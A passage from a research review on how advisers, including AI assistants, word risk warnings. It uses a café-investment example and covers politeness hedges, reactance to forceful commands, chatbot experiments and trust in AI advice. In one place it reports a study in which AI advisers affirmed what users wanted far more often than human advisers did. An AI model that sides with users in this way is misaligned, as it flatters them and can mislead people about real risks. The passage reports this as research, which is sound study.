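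| Condition | Share who heard tact | Best-fitting probability if they heard tact | Best-fitting probability if they heard doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 71% | 57% |
| Deafness | 60% | 74% | 55% |

When the news was worse, people were more likely to take "possibly" as tact and assume that the real probability was higher. The 295 participants who took the word as genuine doubt for both conditions rated them almost equally likely (57% and 56%). This suggests that deafness seemed more likely mainly because its seriousness made people suspect tact.

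Because patients interpret "possibly" differently, a doctor who uses it will mislead some of them whether or not the doubt is real. A doctor who is unsure will alarm the patients who take it as tact, and one who is softening a near-certainty will falsely reassure the rest. The same applies to an assistant that tells the café user they could "possibly" lose their savings.

Speakers add to the confusion because some do understate the risk. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose their value. Participants chose from seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", then picked the option that best described their intention. A phrase that meant less than even odds was chosen by 6% of those who had only wanted to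 inform, 27% of those who had wanted to be tactful, and 47% of those who had been cautious in case they were wrong. When the bad news was that a friend's second-hand car might break down, the figures were 14%, 51% and 42%. The tactful and cautious groups had only 17 to 35 people each.

A listener who corrected for this by raising every polite estimate would often be wrong, because 35% of the tactful speakers in the shares scenario overstated the risk, about the same proportion as among the plain informers. Stating the risk as a number does not entirely remove the problem. Sirota and Juanchich (2012) extended the work to numerical probabilities in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* and found that listeners who assumed the speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted those upwards too.

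Seeing through politeness also takes effort. Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011), in *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, had 356 Belgian students imagine, for example, giving a speech and hearing that "some people hated your speech", then asked whether it was possible that everybody had hated it. About 55% said yes, taking 13.9 seconds on average, compared with 10.2 seconds for those who said no. When students had to memorise a pattern of dots at the same time, only 44% said yes. For the flattering version, "some people loved your speech", the extra task raised the share who thought everybody might have loved it from 27% to 44%. The experiment used only two scenarios, so its timings are rough. Still, it suggests that busy people are more likely to take softened criticism at face value, as a user skimming a long reply about their café plan may well do.

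*Believing What You're Told* questions whether the difficulty lies in understanding. It separates what a listener takes a sentence to mean from whether the listener believes it. Someone may understand that "some people" means "not everybody" but suspect that this is untrue. On this account, the listener understands the adviser but trusts them less, which is hardly better for the adviser.

In conversation, people can rely on cues other than wording. Across eight experiments, *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms* found that a long pause before a polite statement signalled bad news more effectively than opening with "Well". A typed reply from an assistant has no such pause, so the wording alone has to show that the news is bad.

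### Softened warnings in medicine and aviation

Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011), in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, argue that this ambiguity can be useful when little is at stake, as with a friend's bad haircut, and dangerous in an emergency or a treatment decision. People are also most inclined to be polite about grave subjects, as the formula predicts, because a greater imposition calls for more softening.

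People may soften bad news with expressions of regret or indirect wording rather than with more hedges. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, participants played a health specialist and wrote a letter giving a diagnosis to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and contained more expressions such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly" or "maybe". In eight experiments with 4,143 people, Clelland likewise found that speakers delivering uncertain, threatening news preferred subtler indirectness to words like "possibly", and used "some" and "many" to play down how likely the bad outcome was.

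Some of these softeners make the message less definite, and others don't. "Unfortunately, you have diabetes" is as definite as "You have diabetes", but "Some patients with these results develop diabetes" leaves the reader to guess whether they are among those patients.

Pilots call this kind of softening mitigated speech. Aero Crew News' *Mitigated Speech on the Flight Deck* illustrates its dangers with Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in heavy snow in January 1982 and crashed into a bridge over the Potomac. During the take-off run, the first officer said more than once that something did not look right, but he did not tell the captain to stop, which left the captain only seconds to draw that conclusion himself. We cannot know whether firmer words would have changed the captain's mind.

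Airlines and other companies have responded with assertiveness training, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, it was not yet clear whether such programmes work. Another approach, which Bonnefon suggests in the same article, is to teach pilots to recognise a polite tone of voice as a warning signal. Few users of AI assistants will have had such training.

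### Culture and language

Brown and Levinson thought that people everywhere have face, but that cultures differ in how heavily they weigh social distance, power and particular impositions. These differences may be smaller than stereotypes suggest. After three studies with Chinese and American students, Feng concluded that the two groups processed advice in very similar ways. But students are similar across countries, and two countries are a small sample.

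An AI model's advice also varies with the language it is working in. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested eight models in 13 languages on 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. In one task, the model had to choose whether the user should confront the problem directly, withdraw from it, or take a less direct route such as mediation or compromise. Models recommended confrontation for 34.1% of the questions in English and 28.8% in the other 12 languages. The figure was 23.0% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while German, Dutch and Swedish together matched English.

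Poor translation of the questions does not explain the gap. When Won and Hu translated the questions into the other languages and back into English, and had the models answer in English, the models recommended confrontation for 35.4% of them. The size of the effect varied by model. In this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended confrontation for 38.4% of the back-translated questions in English and 19.3% of the questions in the other languages. The rate for Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models, barely changed (48.9% and 46.3%).

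These figures concern how bluntly the user should treat somebody else, but the wording of the advice followed a different pattern. The models' answers in other languages, once translated into English, contained fewer tentative expressions than their English answers. They also scored lower on attention to feelings and relationships. Both differences were largest for the East Asian languages, where the models recommended the least confrontation. A model can therefore recommend a gentle course of action in fairly unsoftened words. Translation may have removed some of the politeness, since Korean and Japanese express much of it in verb endings that English lacks.

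Telling a model to answer in English as "a native Korean speaker" does not reproduce what it writes in Korean. Across the languages, these imitation answers were generally more direct than the answers the model wrote in the language itself, and they recommended confrontation more often (32.3%). Won and Hu warn that these results are not evidence of how speakers of Korean or any other language advise each other. But a developer who checks an assistant's frankness only in English may misjudge how frank it is in other languages.

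### Softening that leaves the judgement intact

It matters which part of the message the softening changes. An adviser can express goodwill, respect and regret toward the person, and tactfully acknowledge their freedom to decide, without changing the verdict, although each of these can also be expressed in a way that changes it.

| Purpose | Judgement intact | Judgement blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Show goodwill | "I can see why you want to help your friend. I still think the plan is unsound." | "It's a lovely idea, and I'm sure the details will work out." |
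| Show respect for ability | "Your costings are careful. The problem is how much of your savings you would put in." | "Your costings are so careful that you've probably thought about the risk." |
| Leave the choice open | "The decision is yours. My advice is to invest much less." | "There are arguments on both sides, and only you can decide." |
| Express regret | "Unfortunately, I think this plan is unsound." | "Sorry, I may be worrying about nothing." |
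| Admit uncertainty | "I can't tell how likely this café is to fail. If it does, you lose most of your retirement savings." | "This could possibly be a bit risky." |

Nobody has tested these pairs, which apply the findings on hedges to the café. The wording in the middle column also has to be true, so an assistant should not praise careless costings to soften the advice.

The last row is the hardest to get right because an honest adviser is often uncertain. The assistant knows what the user would lose if this café failed, but it doesn't know whether the café will fail, and removing every "might" from its reply would make it more definite than the evidence allows. The intact version expresses doubt only about whether the café will fail, while "possibly a bit risky" makes the whole warning sound uncertain and leaves the user to guess whether the assistant is unsure or just being polite. If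 the assistant has a reliable figure for how often new cafés close, it should give that too, though some users will still suspect that the true figure is worse.

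## Why forceful wording provokes resistance

An adviser who worries that softening a warning will hide it may overcorrect and write, "You must not put your savings into this café." The user will notice the warning, but the command may provoke reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the main theory of reactance in 1966.

### From a command to a rejection

Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that reactance theory starts from people's beliefs about how they may act, which it calls freedoms. People react only to threats to freedoms they think they have, and they react more strongly when the freedom matters to them. The café warning is a hard case because most people care a great deal about deciding what to do with their own savings. The same command should bother someone less if their savings are locked in a pension fund, because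 they don't have that freedom to lose.

A phrase like "you must" makes the user feel that someone is trying to decide for them. This threatens their wish to act without interference, which politeness theorists call negative face. The user gets angry and silently argues with the message ("What does a chatbot know about cafés?"). Both reactions push the user to restore the lost freedom. The most direct way is to do what the assistant forbade and transfer the money that afternoon. Less directly, the user might grow fonder of the café, dismiss the assistant as ignorant, or deny that the investment is risky.

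Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, so they could blame it whenever a message failed to persuade. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed a way to measure it. Participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and list the thoughts they had while reading. Researchers then count the thoughts that oppose the message. In later studies, researchers also ask participants whether the message seemed to be making their decision for them, because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad spelling, without threatening their freedom.

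### Directness and force in the experiments

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and classified the experimenters' wording. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. Forceful versions typically contained imperatives such as "must", absolute claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader had no choice. Mild versions often used words such as "could" and "consider".

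This contrast mixes directness with force. The table applies the contrast to the café and adds a middle column for wording that is direct but not controlling.

| Feature | Forceful | Direct without force | Suggestive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "You must cut this investment." | "I recommend cutting this investment." | "You could consider a smaller investment." |
| Judgement | "It is impossible to deny that this plan is reckless." | "I think this plan is unsound." | "Some people might find this plan a little risky." |
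| Choice | "You have no choice but to protect your savings." | "The decision is yours. I advise against this plan." | "You may want to think about your savings." |

An experiment that compares only the forceful and suggestive columns cannot show whether readers dislike commands or plain judgements. Reynolds-Tylus notes that researchers commonly define freedom-threatening language by its explicitness, and argues that explicit messages are threatening by nature, though people sometimes appreciate frankness. In *Politeness Judgments in Personal Relationships*, Dillard, Wilson and colleagues (1997) more usefully classify requests by explicitness (roughly, how plainly the speaker asks), dominance (how much power the speaker asserts) and argument (whether the speaker gives reasons). Explicitness is close to what we call directness, and dominance is close to force.

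### How much persuasion is lost

The health studies supported each step of the theory. Forceful language made people feel that their freedom was under threat, people who felt threatened were angrier and argued back more, and people who reacted this way were less persuaded. Petrova reports that the last link was consistent but relatively weak. Results varied widely between studies. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting one "must" out of three may achieve very little.

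*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) gives figures for the individual links, based on 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. The two meta-analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Forceful language and anger | 0.21 |
| Forceful language and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
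| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion forceful wording costs by making people angry:

0.21 × −0.23 ≈ −0.05

A correlation of −0.05 is very small. If it were the whole effect, the average reader of a forceful message would be less persuaded than about 54% of those who read a mild one, where 50% would mean no difference. The same calculation for negative thoughts gives a correlation of −0.03. The two add up to only −0.08, and even that total partly counts the same reaction twice.

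The calculation illustrates how a noticeable rise in anger can go with a small loss of persuasion, but it does not give the total effect of forceful wording. It assumes that anger causes the loss, although people who already disagree with a message probably get angrier at it. The correlations also come from different sets of comparisons, 28 for language and anger and 42 for anger and persuasion. Anger is also only one way that forceful wording can affect persuasion. A command might convey urgency, which could help, or make the adviser seem arrogant, which could hurt. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*, a study of 396 people, Bernard found that forceful messages about exercise and nutrition felt threatening and provoked reactance, yet produced more positive attitudes than milder ones.

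The size of the effect also varies between people and situations. Reynolds-Tylus reports that people who are especially prone to reactance feel more threatened by persuasive messages and resist them more. According to Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a press release about Li and Shi's work, forceful language provokes more reactance in text than in richer media such as video, and more when it concerns habits. The difference between media puts an assistant that types its warnings at a disadvantage. The effect of habits should matter less for the café user, who is making a single investment.

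### When a warning backfires

A forceful message can persuade less than a mild one without causing a boomerang, in which a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended. Suppose that users like ours invest 80% of their savings when nobody warns them and 60% after a mild warning. If they invest 70% after a forceful warning, it is half as effective as the mild one but still better than no warning. It boomerangs only if they invest more than 80%.

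Detecting a boomerang effect therefore requires a comparison group that gets no message. Li and Shi compared forceful language with milder language, so their correlations cannot show a boomerang effect. The university nevertheless claimed in its press release that forceful language makes audiences do the opposite of what they are asked.

*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. Some people read that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about global warming and others read nothing about the climate, which is the right comparison for testing whether the message backfires. The message moved attitudes slightly in the intended direction, by 0.09 standard deviations overall, 0.11 among liberals and 0.06 among conservatives, although earlier studies had suggested that it provokes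 reactance in conservatives. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but 20 samples give limited power to detect one. The confidence interval for conservatives ran from −0.003 to 0.13, so the message may have had no effect on them, but a substantial average backfire is unlikely. Rode and colleagues conclude that conservatives may resist the message without moving away from it.

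These messages reported a fact and gave no orders, so they are better evidence about plainly stating unwelcome information than about saying "you must".

However, a message can boomerang, moving people away from the position it recommends. *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure* describes an experiment in which a highly threatening message about recycling made people's attitudes and intentions less favourable to recycling than a control group's. The experiment had 143 participants in five groups, or about 29 per group if the groups were equal, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

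### Chatbots that command, suggest or hesitate

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested how people respond to forceful advice from a chatbot. They recruited 158 Americans online and asked each to imagine two situations, one personal (diet, sleep or spending) and one that affects society (travel, water use or voting). In the diet scenario, the participant has high blood pressure and has decided to eat better, but now intends to order fast food. Participants typed their intention to a chatbot, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated a correction of one or two sentences.

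The researchers assigned each participant to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot wrote replies such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese", followed by what to eat instead. The polite one acknowledged the person's choice and asked whether they had considered something lighter. The hesitant one seemed to let its disapproval slip, with an "um" or "uh", before correcting itself and making a suggestion. Participants then rated the reply from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their intention.

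| | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Said they would change their action | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Said it had no effect on their intention | 52.0% | 27.3% | 40.4% |

The polite chatbot was the most persuasive and provoked the least anger, though its average persuasiveness score was still below the midpoint of the scale. The direct chatbot did worst. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This person accepted that the advice was correct and rejected it anyway, as reactance theory predicts.

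Participants also criticized the polite chatbot, calling it bland, generic and monotone. One said they would "probably just forget about it", and some wanted it to be firmer. In this single exchange, the three styles still scored about equally on grabbing attention and making people stop and think. People who use an assistant every day might tire of the blandness, but the experiment did not test repeated use.

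Some participants compared the hesitant chatbot to a sarcastic friend and liked being called out, while others felt shamed or thought it was rude. An honest assistant could not simply copy this style, because the researchers had instructed the model to pretend to reveal its opinion by accident.

The results are weaker evidence about directness than the chatbots' labels suggest, because the chatbots also differed in other ways. The researchers told the direct chatbot to name the wrong behaviour and the right one, and said it need not give reasons, while the other two were free to explain their advice. In Dillard's terms, the direct chatbot was explicit and dominant and offered no argument, and any of these could explain why it did worse. Cox and colleagues chose this design to have a clear threat to autonomy as a baseline, and point out that participants mostly complained about style. But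 Feng's experiments on human advice found that adding reasons raises people's intention to act, so explanations may account for part of the polite chatbot's lead. The study did not test a plain judgement with a reason and no command.

The participants also imagined their situations, and the researchers did not measure what anyone later ate, bought or did. One researcher classified the written intentions without knowing which chatbot each person had seen. The statistical test treated the 316 answers as independent, although each person gave two, so it overstates how certain the differences are. In every scenario, the person had already decided to follow the recommendation that the chatbot repeated. The café user has made no such decision and could resist more.

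The direct style was less persuasive on societal matters (2.39) than on personal ones (2.84). One participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". People may resist more when they think a subject is none of the adviser's business. This is a risk when a user has asked an assistant only to edit a plan.

### Robots that push people

Impolite encouragement sometimes works. In *Is this all you can do?*, Rea, Schneider and Kanda (2021) had 24 people do squats in front of a robot that encouraged them politely or impolitely. They exercised harder for the impolite robot and felt competitive with it. They found the polite robot friendly but sometimes insincere. The study measured actual effort, but it was small, and being rude is different from issuing commands.

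By contrast, *The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) found that threatening robots provoke reactance, especially when the robot's goals differ from the person's. This may explain why the exercise robot's insults led people to do more squats. They had agreed to exercise, so they already wanted roughly what the robot wanted, whereas the café user and the assistant disagree about the goal itself. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

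It is also unclear whether people accept forceful advice more readily from a more humanlike adviser. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), a robot with head movements, facial expressions and an expressive voice provoked more reactance than less lifelike advisers, particularly among people who felt involved in the task. But Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice in which commands provoked more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues. Developers therefore cannot rely on a friendly face or voice to make commands acceptable.

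### Reminding people that they are free to choose

If people resist advice because it threatens their freedom, an adviser could try restoring that freedom. The best-known way is the "but you are free" technique, in which someone asks for a favour, such as change for the bus, and adds "But you are free to accept or refuse." Vice's *get what you want from people* reports on a 2013 meta-analysis of the technique by the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter, covering 42 studies and about 22,000 people. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the technique doubled the chance that people would say yes.

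That figure now looks too high. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) analysed 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. In the seven studies with a low risk of bias, the average was only 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. These seven studies give no clear evidence of an effect, though they don't rule out a moderate one. The technique also worked better face to face than in other settings, and handing over a few coins is much easier than giving up a plan.

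Health researchers have tested a similar reminder at the end of persuasive messages. In *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages*, Miller, Lane and colleagues (2007) used the wording "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself" after a message about physical activity. College students who read it felt less threatened than those who read a neutral ending. In the recycling experiment, a similar reminder reduced the feeling of threat after a forceful message but made no difference after a mild one. Reynolds-Tylus describes a 2015 study of radio advertisements for organ donation in which the reminder did not help. That reminder was under ten words long, though, and earlier ones had run to more than 50.

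These results suggest that the reminder mainly reduces the resistance caused by a command, so it would make less difference if the assistant never wrote "you must".

Giving people several actions to choose from may work better than telling them they have a choice. Reynolds-Tylus reviews an experiment by Shen in which students felt less threatened when a skin-cancer message recommended two options, such as sunscreen or protective clothing, than when it recommended one. The difference was larger when the language was controlling.

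Presenting the opposing view can also lower resistance, but it can make the advice less persuasive. *Responses to Position-Disconfirming Meta-Advice* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people should advise others to get vaccinated. Participants reacted less strongly against advice they disagreed with when they also saw advice they agreed with. But seeing both made them less likely to think the unwelcome advice reflected a social norm, which made them less favourable to it. An assistant that presents the case for the café alongside its warning might calm the user but also make the warning look like one opinion among many.

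### The café warning without commands

A forceful warning might read, "You must not go ahead with this plan. You have to keep your savings out of the café!" The version below is at least as clear:

"I think this plan is unsound because one failed business could cost you most of your retirement savings. I recommend putting in only what you can afford to lose. You could invest a smaller sum now, or wait until you can see a year of the café's accounts. The decision is yours."

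By saying "I recommend" rather than "you must", the assistant states its view without claiming authority over what the user does. It also gives its reason, which the direct chatbot in Cox's experiment did not have to do. Both options protect the savings, as long as the user still invests only what they can afford to lose after the year is up. Listing the original plan as an equally good third option just to make the user feel freer would be misleading. These choices are inferences from the research, and the studies above did not test this wording.

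An assistant can avoid controlling language and still use the word "must". If the user has to pay tax on money they withdraw from a pension, the assistant should write "You must pay tax on this withdrawal." That sentence reports a rule that applies whatever the assistant thinks of the café, and softening it to "You might want to consider the tax" would hide a cost the user needs to know about.

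## Who is advising: expertise, trust and being an AI

A user might respond differently to the same warning about the café depending on whether it came from an accountant, a sister or an AI assistant. Psychologists have mostly studied the adviser's influence by asking people to estimate numbers, because it is easy to measure how far advice shifts a numerical estimate.

### How far advice moves an estimate

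In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) first estimates something, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers use the three numbers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the café user expects the business to make £60,000 a year, an adviser predicts £20,000, and the user settles on £48,000. The user has moved £12,000 of the £40,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.30. The weight would be 0 if the user ignored the adviser and 1 if the user adopted the adviser's figure.

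If two people guess independently and there is no reason to prefer either guess, averaging the two is usually better than choosing one. That means giving the other person's guess a weight of 0.50. Most people give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice depending on what they heard about the adviser, and what the café estimate would be after the same shift.

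| Description of the adviser | Average shift | Shift corrected for possible missing studies | Café estimate after the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as a novice | 32% | 29% | £47,200 |
| Neutral, such as another participant | 37% | 36% | £45,200 |
| High quality, such as an expert | 48% | 41% | £40,800 |

The correction assumes that some studies with small shifts were never published. It narrows the gap between the best and worst advisers from 16 points to 12, although statistical tests found no clear sign of publication bias within any of the three groups.

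People clearly gave more weight to an adviser with a good description, but the difference between a poor description and a neutral one was small and uncertain. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people weigh the risk of bad advice more heavily than the chance of good advice, so they treat an unknown adviser much like a poor one. The judges' age and gender made no detectable difference, and neither did how individualistic their country was.

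### Why distant advice gets less weight

People know the reasons for their own estimates better than the reasons for anyone else's. The café user may have counted customers at a rival café and gone through the friend's figures, but sees only the adviser's estimate of £20,000. Changing an estimate can also mean admitting a mistake.

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv reported in 2004 that people gave advice less weight the further it lay from their own first estimate. Someone who is fairly sure of £60,000 will find an adviser who says £50,000 sensible, but may conclude that one who predicts a loss has misunderstood the business. That conclusion is reasonable if the first estimate is sound. But if the estimate is badly wrong, good advice will be far from it, so the people who most need correcting will see the most reason to doubt the adviser.

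Advice that a user gives less weight can still change their estimate more. If a user expects a profit of £60,000 and gives a weight of 0.5 to a forecast of £50,000, their estimate falls by £5,000. A weight of only 0.2 on a forecast of a £20,000 loss lowers it by £16,000. An adviser who softens a forecast to seem more reasonable may therefore persuade less, besides being dishonest.

The user could also lower the profit forecast to £40,800 a year and still invest all the savings, because a café with that profit still looks like a success. The judge-advisor experiments show how far people trust an adviser's number, but trust is only part of what decides whether they act.

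### Credibility, warmth and competence

Persuasion researchers usually divide the credibility of a source, such as an adviser, into expertise and trustworthiness. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues in which credible sources changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than less credible sources did, measured immediately after the message. The size of the effect depended partly on how much people already knew and how strong their existing attitudes were.

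Evidence that credible sources change attitudes does not show that they change behaviour. *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of their effect on behaviour and the settings in which they work best. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* describes signs that encouraged people in a university residence to take the stairs. The signs worked no better when they cited a doctor and a leading medical journal than when they cited a student and Facebook. The researchers suggest that residents may have trusted any sign the university allowed, or may never have noticed whom it cited.

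Psychologists say people judge each other on warmth (whether someone seems sincere and caring) and competence (whether they seem capable). *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics* (Lu, 2026) tested both with advice on the discussion site Reddit. The 180 participants read a parent's post about a family conflict and one of four versions of the same reply, then rated the reply from 1 to 7. The reply opened with encouragement ("I think you're a great parent"), included some personal background about the adviser, did both, or did neither.

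| | Neither | Background | Encouragement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser seems competent | 5.10 | 5.59 | 5.42 | 5.45 |
| Advice suits the problem | 5.27 | 5.33 | 5.49 | 5.84 |
| "I would follow the advice" | 5.00 | 5.42 | 5.49 | 5.56 |

Encouragement made the adviser seem warmer, and background made the adviser seem more competent. Only the version with both produced a statistically significant rise in intention to follow the advice. That rise was 0.56 points, compared with 0.49 for encouragement alone, so adding background made almost no difference. This hardly supports Lu's interpretation of the result as a sign that warmth and competence add up. Neither addition made readers more confident that the advice would solve the problem. Participants were also judging advice to a stranger, so they had no plan of their own to give up.

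An AI assistant can encourage people truthfully, but it has never raised a child or run a café, and it would be lying if it claimed otherwise. It also lacks most of the usual credentials. In experiments described by the UCI School of Social Ecology, people put more trust in fictional experts who had relevant degrees, longer experience and recognition from their peers. An assistant can show competence only through the advice itself, for example by working out what the user would have left to live on if their café failed.

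### Why the adviser seemed to matter less among friends

The adviser's traits had no significant direct effect among the friends that MacGeorge and colleagues studied. In the judge-advisor experiments, however, a short description of the adviser could make a large difference. The two results are compatible for three reasons.

Judges usually know little more than the adviser's number and description. People advised by a friend hear suggestions and reasons, and can ask questions, so they can assess the advice itself. People also choose friends they like and trust, which probably left little variation in trust for the survey to detect. The experimenters created variation in trust by assigning different descriptions to advisers.

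The third reason is statistical. If trusting a friend makes the friend's idea seem more likely to work, the resulting influence counts in MacGeorge's model as an effect of content. But the weight of advice includes both the adviser's direct and indirect influence.

### From algorithm aversion to trusted chatbots

Early research on advice from machines studied simpler systems than chatbots and produced two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm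 rather than a person.

Dietvorst's participants had seen the model err, while Logg's mostly knew only that the advice came from an algorithm. Logg's participants also favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement instead of another person's. The café user faces this less favourable choice, between the assistant's view and their own.

Recent experiments suggest that people now take an AI's advice about as readily as a person's. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people moved from their first forecast toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. This "weight of advice" was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The researchers excluded cases in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because dividing by a very small gap can produce absurd weights.

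AI advice can also seem warm. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked replies from language models above the top-voted Reddit comments on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from that source again. These rankings did not come from the people with the problems.

Some of the trust people place in AI advisers may depend on the adviser agreeing with them, and that trust may not last once the adviser first raises a serious objection. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Participants found advisers less manipulative the more the advisers seemed to side with them, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers.

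Moral advice is the main exception to these favourable findings. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules instead of the best overall outcome.

### When the AI gives bad reasons

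Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, examined this gap between trust and influence in three experiments. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice changed their answers by a similar amount in both cases.

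The second experiment gave half of its 490 participants a reason to distrust the AI. Everyone answered a dilemma, then put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them useful replies and the other half ridiculous ones, such as recommending "daily interpretive dance sessions" to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version at 38 and the ridiculous one at −33. All of them then read sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. Those who had used the better version said they were more willing to follow the chatbot's advice, but the quality of its earlier replies had no detectable effect on how much participants changed their answers.

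The third experiment varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the good chatbot, which then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

- With good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- With no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length.
- With absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and would resent the lower price.

Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none. Answers moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when the advice gave no reasons, and about 7 points the other way when the reasons were absurd. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. The evidence for a difference between absurd reasons and none is much stronger, because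 the researchers assigned people to those conditions at random.

Researchers have concluded that people defer to an AI's recommendation when it "seems good enough" and stop deferring when something is obviously wrong. This also complicates one explanation for the difference between friends and laboratory judges. If people ignored the adviser's identity because they were weighing the reasons, removing the reasons should have made the advice less persuasive.

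Despite these results, giving reasons could still help with the café warning. Everyone already knows that $100 is worth having, so the good reasons told participants little that could change their minds. The café user, however, may not have noticed that one failed business could consume their retirement savings. In Feng and Burleson's experiments, explaining why an action would work raised people's intention to act. Participants in the AI experiments also had no laptop to sell, and people defer more easily when they give nothing up by following the advice.

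The results are less reassuring about mistakes. Participants rejected talk of sentient laptops, but a flawed financial argument may be harder to reject because it doesn't look absurd. An assistant that misread the user's pension could give a fluent but wrong warning that "seems good enough". Giving reasons would be useful in that case even if it persuaded nobody, because the user could check them and find the error.

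### How confident the adviser should sound

People often, but not always, take confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things through saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The pattern disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Reflective people apparently expect experts to recognize what nobody can predict.

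A reflective user might therefore think an assistant ignorant if it announced "This café will fail." But the assistant would not seem any wiser if it hesitated over how much the user would lose if the café did fail. Applying this to AI is an inference, since the study concerned advisers in general.

Tone matters as well as certainty. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports that people's trust in an AI adviser depended more on whether its style suited the seriousness of the situation than on whether it sounded friendly or logical. A breezy tone that suits a question about a café's menu may undermine a warning about the user's old age.

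### Whether criticism from an AI hurts less

Criticism may plausibly hurt less when it comes from an AI, because part of the pain of criticism is losing standing with someone whose opinion matters. If an assistant criticizes a user's plan to open a café, the user won't have to face it socially afterwards, and it won't gossip about the plan.

The evidence gives this argument little support. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) found that help from an AI threatened people's self-image more than help from a human colleague did, even when they had asked for it. The researchers suggest that people are more comfortable accepting a colleague's help because they expect to return the favour, which they don't expect to do with an AI.

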